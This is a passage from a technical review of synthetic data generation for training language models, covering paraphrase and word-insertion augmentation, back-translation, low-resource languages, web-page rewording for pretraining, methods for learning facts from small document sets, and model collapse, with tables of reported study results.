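When Cegin and colleagues trained all of a classifier's weights, paraphrases were significantly better than word insertion in 242 of 684 comparisons, significantly worse in 43, and not significantly different in 399. The published table appears to count each tie twice, so the totals here include only half of its ties. With QLoRA, a low-memory version of LoRA, the result was much closer, with paraphrases better in 219 comparisons and worse in 190.

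Paraphrases helped most with 5 to 20 seeds per label. Where they helped, they raised accuracy relative to word insertion by 2–11% with full training and by 3–17% with QLoRA. With 30 or more seeds, these gains shrank to 0.5–4% and 1.5–6%, respectively. RoBERTa, usually the most accurate of the three classifiers, gained the least from paraphrases. With QLoRA, it did better with word insertion more often than with paraphrases.

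Cegin and colleagues conclude that language models are worth the extra cost only when seeds are very scarce. But the $4.70 difference is small for a single dataset and would buy only a few human labels, so the better reason to try word insertion once there are about 30 seeds is that it often works just as well. The study used a plain paraphrase prompt, without the hints that improved student models in the group's other experiments, so better prompts might extend the advantage of paraphrasing.

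### Rare emotions, and what copying can do

In that study, every option reworded existing text. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, also tested new examples. They used GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions. They added data for the five rarest emotions, from grief (75 comments) to embarrassment (291), and trained two small classifiers.

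The baseline copied the existing comments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 paraphrased them and also wrote new comments, given either no examples or five. Back-translation used five translation systems with ten languages each. The table gives the F1 score on the five rare emotions, averaged over the versions of each method.

| Added data | Versions | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.211 | 0.174 |
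| Copies (the larger amount) | 1 | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| Paraphrases | 6 | 0.299 | 0.259 |
| New comments | 4 | 0.301 | 0.283 |
| Back-translations | 5 | 0.332 | 0.332 |

Copying did better than the average set of paraphrases or new comments, so much of the gain must come from showing the student the rare emotions more often, not from new wording. A failed version of back-translation also supports this. Texts back-translated with GPT-4 Turbo had an average embedding similarity of only 0.15 to the originals, so most had probably lost their meaning, yet the students trained on them still scored 0.309 and 0.313.

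The best back-translations, made with DeepL, raised DistilBERT's F1 to 0.387. They changed fewer words than the paraphrases did and kept the meaning better. Using ten languages probably also avoided most of the duplicates that Cegin and colleagues found. But results varied more within each method than between methods. LaBSE's scores with paraphrases, for example, ranged from 0.256 to 0.388. The test set also has few comments for the rare emotions. The study is therefore weak evidence for any ranking of the methods, but it is a good reason to include plain copying as a baseline.

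### Ten examples per label in eleven languages

Having few seeds is an even bigger problem in languages that the generator handles poorly. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) tested ways of writing new examples in eleven languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili. They had ten real examples per label and generated 100 new ones, using Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The student was XLM-R, a small multilingual model. In some versions, the generator also reviewed its own samples and rejected poor ones. The table gives the average F1 score on a scale of 0 to 100.

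| Training data | Intent | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from a description of the label | 82.5 | 69.6 | 64.4 |
| Generated from English examples, with review | 84.8 | 73.7 | 66.0 |
| Generated from examples in the target language | 85.3 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| The same, with review | 86.7 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| The same, with review and label description | 87.7 | 73.0 | 68.6 |
| 100 real examples per label | 92.8 | 84.0 | 78.3 |

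Examples in the target language plus a review worked best overall. The best version came within about five points of real data for intents and seven for sentiment, but was ten points behind for topics. English examples worked almost as well for topics, perhaps because people created the topic dataset by translating English sentences.

Welsh was the hardest language. Even the best method left an average gap of 11.5 points to real data, compared with 3.1 for German. The smallest Gemma model rejected 65% of its own Welsh samples for the topic task. For Welsh and Azerbaijani, generated data stopped helping at about 50 to 60 samples per label, while more real data continued to help. A larger generator narrowed the best method's gap only modestly, from 6.8 points with Llama 3 8B to 5.6 with the 70B version.

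Anikina and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so their study shows how to write new examples from ten seeds but not whether rewording those seeds would have worked better.

### Whether better solvers write better data

*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark, AgoraBench, to test whether the models that do best on benchmarks are also the best generators. Six models each wrote 10,000 training examples for maths, code and instruction-following, using three methods: writing new examples from seeds, answering a fixed set of instructions, and improving existing examples. The student trained on these examples was always the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

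The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the student with Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model:

$$\text{PGR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{student} - \text{base model}}{\text{Meta's tuned model} - \text{base model}}$$

If the base model scores 40, Meta's version 60 and the student 50, the PGR is 50%. A negative value means the training lowered the base model's score. The table gives averages over the three subjects.

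| Generator | Own benchmark average | New examples | New answers | Improved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8% | 35.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1% | 28.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 25.3% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.1% | 24.0% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 24.9% | 21.5% | −4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 22.8% | 19.4% | 5.6% |

Kim and colleagues find no strong link between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to generate data. The link is missing mainly for new and improved examples. When writing new coding problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.7% and the 405B version only 12.6%. For new answers, however, the average scores follow the models' own ability exactly, which makes sense because benchmarks test answering questions rather than inventing them. The pattern is tentative, since it rests on only six generators,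 all from 2024, and *OpenThoughts* contains a counterexample. For maths questions, a student trained on answers by QwQ-32B averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for answers by DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scored much higher on several of the benchmarks.

These results are consistent with Scale AI's weak-generator test, because Llama 2 7B was too weak to write useful maths questions and Llama 3.1 8B is a far better model. Above some minimum level of skill, a more capable generator apparently does not guarantee better new examples, so it can make sense to spend the budget on quantity. In maths and instruction-following, 50,000 new examples by GPT-4o mini produced better students than 10,000 by GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost. The prompt matters too. One that took over two hours to develop scored about four points higher on average than one written in under ten minutes.

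### Matching the method to the conditions

None of these studies compares attribute-based prompting with both new and reworded examples. AttrPrompt matched plain prompts with 5% of their generation budget, but that comparison used no seeds. Classification studies also rarely generate more than 15 new versions per seed, so they offer little guidance on large budgets. The table lists the best-supported method for each condition.

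| Condition | Reasoning problems | Text classification |
|---|---|---|
| No seeds | No direct test | Attribute-based prompts over plain ones |
| Few seeds, small budget | New answers (100 seeds, ratio below 27) | Model-written paraphrases over word insertion (5 to 20 seeds per label) |
| Few seeds, large budget | New questions (100 seeds, ratio above 51) | No direct test |
| Many seeds, small budget | New answers (1,000 seeds, ratio below 8) | Word insertion, which is cheaper and often as good (30 to 100 seeds per label) |
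| Many seeds, large budget | Disputed: new questions for school-level tasks, new answers for graduate-level ones | No direct test |
| Very weak generator | Rephrased questions over new ones | No direct test |
| Strong generator | New answers or new questions, depending on the budget | No direct test |
| Checkable answers | New answers; discarding the wrong ones made no difference for SQL | No direct test |
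| No checkable answers | New answers at a low budget ratio, new questions at a high one | New examples, with a review by the generator |

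## New text or rephrased text: pretraining and learning new facts

Pretraining uses far too much text for anyone to choose seeds by hand or check each sample. A developer can have a generator reword existing web pages, which is paraphrase augmentation at very large scale, or have it write textbook-style text about a list of topics, in which case it has to supply the facts as well as the words. Someone who wants a model to learn the contents of a few hundred specialist documents faces the same choice on a much smaller scale.

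### Rewriting web pages

In 2023, Microsoft's Phi models showed that small models could do well after training partly on generated textbooks. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues objected that this approach needs an expensive generator with broad knowledge, and that choosing topics to suit the tests may explain some of the good results. Their method, WRAP, takes its topics and facts from web pages, so a small generator is enough.

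Maini's team, from Apple and Carnegie Mellon, had Mistral 7B reword passages from C4, a large collection of web text. Each prompt asked for one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and difficult, or a question-and-answer conversation. The team limited passages to 300 tokens because Mistral often lost information when rewording longer ones. They then trained the student model on equal amounts of reworded and original text so that it would also learn to handle typos and untidy writing.

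A student model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.3% for one trained only on original web text, with twice as much of it. Two tests accounted for nearly nine tenths of that gain, so the benefit may be narrower than the average implies. Maini and colleagues also report that WRAP made pretraining about three times faster.

WRAP's four styles are attribute values, so the method combines paraphrasing with attribute-based prompting. In the notation used for those methods, with $m$ pages, the generated texts follow

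$$p(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_a q(a)\,p(x \mid z_i, a)$$

The content $z_i$ comes from a real page, and the designer chooses the distribution $q(a)$ of styles. *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation* (2025) extends this to a much larger set of attributes. A model proposes five pairs of genre and audience for each page, and each pair yields a new version of the page. The genre sets the text's purpose, structure and depth, and the audience description includes age, education and profession. An airline's page about baggage rules might become a tutorial for first-time travellers and an analysis for travel agents.

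Rewording billions of passages takes computing power that could have gone into longer training. *RePro* (2025) tests this trade-off with a one-billion-parameter model trained to reword pages faithfully. With the same total computing budget, rewording gave better results than training longer on the best original pages in all five groups of tests.

### Rephrased pages against generated textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of new and rephrased text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral 7B to reword web pages in a Wikipedia style or as questions and answers, and to write textbook chapters from outlines based on web text. Generated text made up none, a third, two thirds or all of the training data. They then measured each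 model's loss when predicting text from 15 mostly human-written sources.

Reworded text alone was no better than ordinary web text. But at large data budgets, a student trained on one third reworded text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than one trained on web text alone. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not.

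Kang and colleagues' results support the conclusion that textbook-style data lowers performance when it makes up a large proportion of the mixture or when there is little training data. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that such data often lowers performance even in mixtures. A small model from 2023 wrote the textbooks and had to supply the facts itself. The study tested larger generators only for rephrasing, so it is unclear how much better a stronger model's textbooks would be.

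Rephrasing has a larger lead in results from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) tested the company's own method, BeyondWeb, which rewords selected web pages in many formats and styles. Pratyush Maini, first author of the WRAP paper, was also a lead researcher on this one. The comparison included Cosmopedia, a public set of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral, and Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's collection of web pages reworded with several prompts. Generated text made up 40% of each mixture. The table gives average accuracy on 14 tests.

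| Generated part of the data | 1B student, 1 trillion tokens | 3B student, 180 billion tokens | 8B student, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (web text only) | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| WRAP, questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

Textbook-style text (Cosmopedia) and rewording in a single format (WRAP) scored about the same. Cosmopedia was at a disadvantage in the longest run because it has only 27 billion tokens, so the student saw each one about 15 times. In the shorter runs, with fewer than three repeats, it scored slightly higher than WRAP. The two collections that reword pages in many ways scored clearly higher than both, but they also started from better pages than the WRAP version did, so variety may not explain all of their lead.

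A smaller experiment helps explain why generated textbooks help. DatologyAI had an 8-billion-parameter model summarise web pages, then trained a 1B student on 20 billion tokens, half of them summaries. The student scored 46.7%, compared with 47.1% when trained with Cosmopedia and 45.5% when the web pages were repeated instead. Much of the benefit of textbooks may therefore come from packing more information into fewer words. BeyondWeb reached 50.4%, but it is DatologyAI's own product, so the comparison with its rivals calls for some caution.

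### Which format to ask for

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), mostly at Hugging Face, compared rewording prompts in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* Gemma 3 1B reworded pages from FineWeb-HQ, a selection of educational web text. A student model with 1.2 billion parameters then trained on 21 billion tokens, half reworded and half original. Scores are averages over 12 tests and appear to be corrected for guessing, which would explain why they look low.

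| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths word problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| Facts extracted into textbook-style passages | 11.81 |
| DCLM web text only | 13.77 |
| FineWeb-HQ only | 11.82 |

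Even a Wikipedia-style paraphrase of FineWeb-HQ added 1.3 points over the original text. Niklaus and colleagues still conclude that most earlier rewording prompts add little to curated web text, because they compare the reworded FineWeb-HQ with DCLM, the best web collection they tested, and few prompts beat it.

The best prompts also ask for more than paraphrases. Given a web page about a bakery, for example, a prompt might ask for a word problem about loaves, which the generator has to make up along with its solution. The page supplies only the subject, so the output is somewhere between rephrased and new text.

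Part of the gain probably comes from making the training data look like the tests. The table format added 18.7 points on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, which alone raises the average by about 1.6 points. Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning fell below those for web text. But format alone does not seem to explain much. When DatologyAI raised the share of naturally conversational pages in its web text from 3.7% to 50%, the student's score rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%.

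Variety also outweighed correctness in the choice of generator. SmolLM2, Hugging Face's own model, produced better training data than five other small models. Yet in a sample of 1,000 maths outputs, only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's. But 115 of Qwen's texts started with the same introduction, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's lead to this variety. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, which could be at least as important.

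FinePhrase is a public set of 486 billion tokens, generated with SmolLM2 in the team's own four formats (maths problems, tables, frequently asked questions and tutorials). Its table version scored 17.18, compared with 13.54 for Nvidia's data. Generating FinePhrase took about 14,700 hours on H100 processors, while an earlier set of 400 billion tokens, reworded by Llama 3.3 70B, took about 352,000 hours.

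### Topics, styles and audiences in generated text

When the generator writes from topics instead of pages, the variety has to come from the prompts. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) studied how much this variety affects pretraining. The team extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write about them, and trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on mixtures of this text with 34 billion tokens of real text.

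They also proposed a new diversity measure, the LLM cluster score. A language model first reads small random samples and proposes criteria for telling the texts apart, such as subject or tone. It then sorts ten random texts at a time into clusters and checks whether each cluster makes sense. After $N$ such rounds, the score is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{S_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of clusters in round $i$ and $S_i$ is the number of texts per cluster. Five clusters of two texts contribute 2.5, and two clusters of five contribute 0.4. The score rose with the students' accuracy, while vocabulary-based measures and ordinary clustering of embeddings gave inconsistent results.

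More topics led to better students, but adding more texts per topic eventually lowered both the score and the accuracy. The datasets also differed in how often they were repeated. Chen and colleagues gave each one the same weight in training, so the student was trained on the smallest set (100,000 topics with ten texts each) about eight times and the largest only once.

Adding styles such as blog posts and academic textbooks to the prompt improved the student. Also choosing a persona as the intended reader gave the best results, which were better than Cosmopedia's. GPT-4o wrote these texts and Mixtral wrote Cosmopedia, so the prompts may not be the only reason for the difference. Diversity in the pretraining data helped even more after instruction tuning. As diversity grew, the smaller student's accuracy before tuning levelled off, but its accuracy after tuning kept rising.

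### How good the generator has to be

A small generator is enough for rewording. Kang and colleagues got better data from Llama 3 8B than from the 3B version, but the 70B version was no better and sometimes worse. At DatologyAI, student models scored 47.3% with a 1B generator, 48.8% with 3B and 49.2% with 8B. In the FinePhrase experiments, Gemma 3 1B matched or beat versions up to 27 times its size, although a complicated prompt that required planning worked better with the 4B model. The threshold differs between studies, but none found a reliable gain above 8 billion parameters.

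A generator's general ability also poorly predicts how well it rewords text. DatologyAI compared four models that averaged between 59.6% and 66.6% on standard tests. Student models trained on their output scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the best data came from the model with the lowest test average, OLMo 2 7B.

Writing from topics seems to be different. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's texts were more diverse and trained better student models than GPT-3.5's, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than the older Mistral 7B. This makes sense because a generator that writes from a topic has to supply the content itself. The evidence is thin, since the test used only the 350-million-parameter student.

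### How much web text to keep

All of these studies found that generated text works best when mixed with real web text, but the best proportion varied. Kang and colleagues found the lowest loss with about 30% reworded text or, for textbook-style text, with less than 5% at small model sizes and budgets. In the FinePhrase experiments, mixes with 10% to 90% generated text all beat web text alone, and those with 60% to 80% did best.

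The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Kang's students were tested on predicting mostly human-written text, which favours training on human-written text. The FinePhrase students were tested on answering questions, which resemble the reworded data. Removing the web text from the FinePhrase mixtures lowered the score from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials but only from 15.31 to 15.20 for maths problems, and most of the loss was in everyday language understanding.

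Rewording can make use of low-quality pages that a filter would normally discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of the FineWeb-HQ text with reworded low-quality pages, the student's score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Using reworded high-quality pages instead raised it to 14.30. DatologyAI found a smaller gap, with 48.6% for reworded low-quality pages and 49.2% for reworded high-quality ones.

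### Teaching a model a small set of documents

A specialist document may state a fact only once, and Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments suggest that paraphrases should help in such cases. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) found that plain paraphrases soon stopped being enough. They tested whether Llama 3 8B could answer multiple-choice questions from memory about 265 articles and short books, which totalled 1.3 million tokens.

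Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo lists the important people, places and ideas in a document.
2. For pairs and triples from this list, it writes a text about how they are related in the document.

The generator might pair "musical instruments" with "partner airlines" from an airline's baggage manual and explain what happens to a cello when another company operates the connecting flight. The manual may cover the two subjects in separate chapters and never connect them. Thirty entries give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each calls for a different text.

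Training on the original documents lowered the model's accuracy slightly from 39.5%. Training on 455 million tokens generated by EntiGraph raised it to 56.2%, and the gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Paraphrases improved the model much more slowly, so Yang and colleagues stopped generating them at 38 million tokens. They used only three fixed paraphrase prompts, and a wider range of styles might have kept improving the model for longer.

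A simplified model explains why EntiGraph can help without adding facts from outside. Suppose that a document states some relations directly and implies others through a chain, as when A is linked to B and B to C. Training on the document teaches only the stated relations. After $t$ generated texts, the share of relations the student has learned is approximately

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

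Here $p$ is the share stated in the documents, and $C$ is the further share that can be worked out from them. The implied relations are divided into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the size of group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one generated text covers a given relation in it. The student learns relations sooner when generated texts are more likely to cover them. EntiGraph must therefore level off too, once no implied relations are left to learn, but its limit is higher than that of a method that only repeats what the documents state.

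In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley (2025) have the generator propose several strategies for studying each document, such as a timeline, a quiz, an analogy or a comparison with a related subject, and then write a text for each. Some of the strategies are paraphrases or questions, so Active Reading includes these simpler methods. The researchers generated about four billion words with each method, trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, and tested it on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports.

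| Training or help | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, told the kind of test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No training, document supplied with the question | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Paraphrases levelled off quickly, which Lin and colleagues put down to the limited number of ways to reword a document. Questions and answers did well at first and then levelled off too, while Active Reading was still improving at four billion words. Telling the generator what kind of test to expect made little difference, so test preparation does not explain Active Reading's lead. Lin and colleagues left out EntiGraph because generated questions had already beaten it in Yang's experiments. *Synthetic Mixed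 Training* (2026) suggests that questions may help by teaching a model to use the facts it has stored.

Supplying the documents with each question is still a strong alternative, and it worked much better on FinanceBench, where many questions require reasoning about the figures. The two approaches can also be combined. With a search system that found the right passages, Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% on Yang's questions, and the version trained with EntiGraph scored 62.6%.

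Learning more documents at once is harder. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Raising the learning rate and increasing the amount of ordinary pretraining text restored the accuracy. They then generated a trillion tokens from six million articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions better than Llama 3.1 405B.

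When paraphrases stop helping also depends on the training setup. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that models with at least 7 billion parameters improved for about 20 exposures to the same text and then got sharply worse, while paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40. For questions that required inference, large training batches prevented this decline, so paraphrases then added almost nothing. Paraphrases still helped models recall facts when batches were small. Paraphrasing slightly hurt a 1-billion-parameter model.

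Large developers do use several paraphrases of each text. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was trained on up to ten versions of its knowledge texts. The paper tests up to 50 versions and finds that selecting texts by how they relate to one another matters more as the number of versions grows. A filter that scores each text separately doesn't account for the versions of the same page it has already accepted.

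### Repeated training on generated text

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when each new model trains on text generated by the previous one. It differs from mode collapse, which can affect a single model. Suppose one airline question in 1,000 is about travelling with a cello. If a generator writes 1,000 questions at that rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions a cello. If those questions replace the original data, the next model has no example to learn from, and the subject will probably not reappear. Adding them to the original data instead keeps the real cello question in every later round.

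Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the mathematics for a simple case, in which each model is a bell curve fitted to $n$ samples per round. If new samples replace the old ones, the variance of the curve eventually shrinks to zero. If they accumulate, the expected variance settles at a fixed share of the original:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

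With 100 samples per round, that share is 98%. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) describes a similar result for linear regression, where keeping all the data limits the error. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that keeping all the data only delays collapse, so it is not settled whether this prevents collapse in real language models.

Accumulation also fails if a filter keeps only samples close to a narrow ideal. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance then falls to zero, even though the original data is still in the set. A hospital that filters generated records by how closely they resemble those of its few patients could lose the rare cases this way.

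Rewording web pages once is much safer than such a loop, because every text starts from a real page and the original pages stay in the mixture. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse after one round of training on reworded text, despite earlier predictions that even 1% of generated data could cause it, but they did not test repeated rounds. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) suggest watching for fewer distinct word sequences and for worse results on rare subjects, which tend to suffer early.
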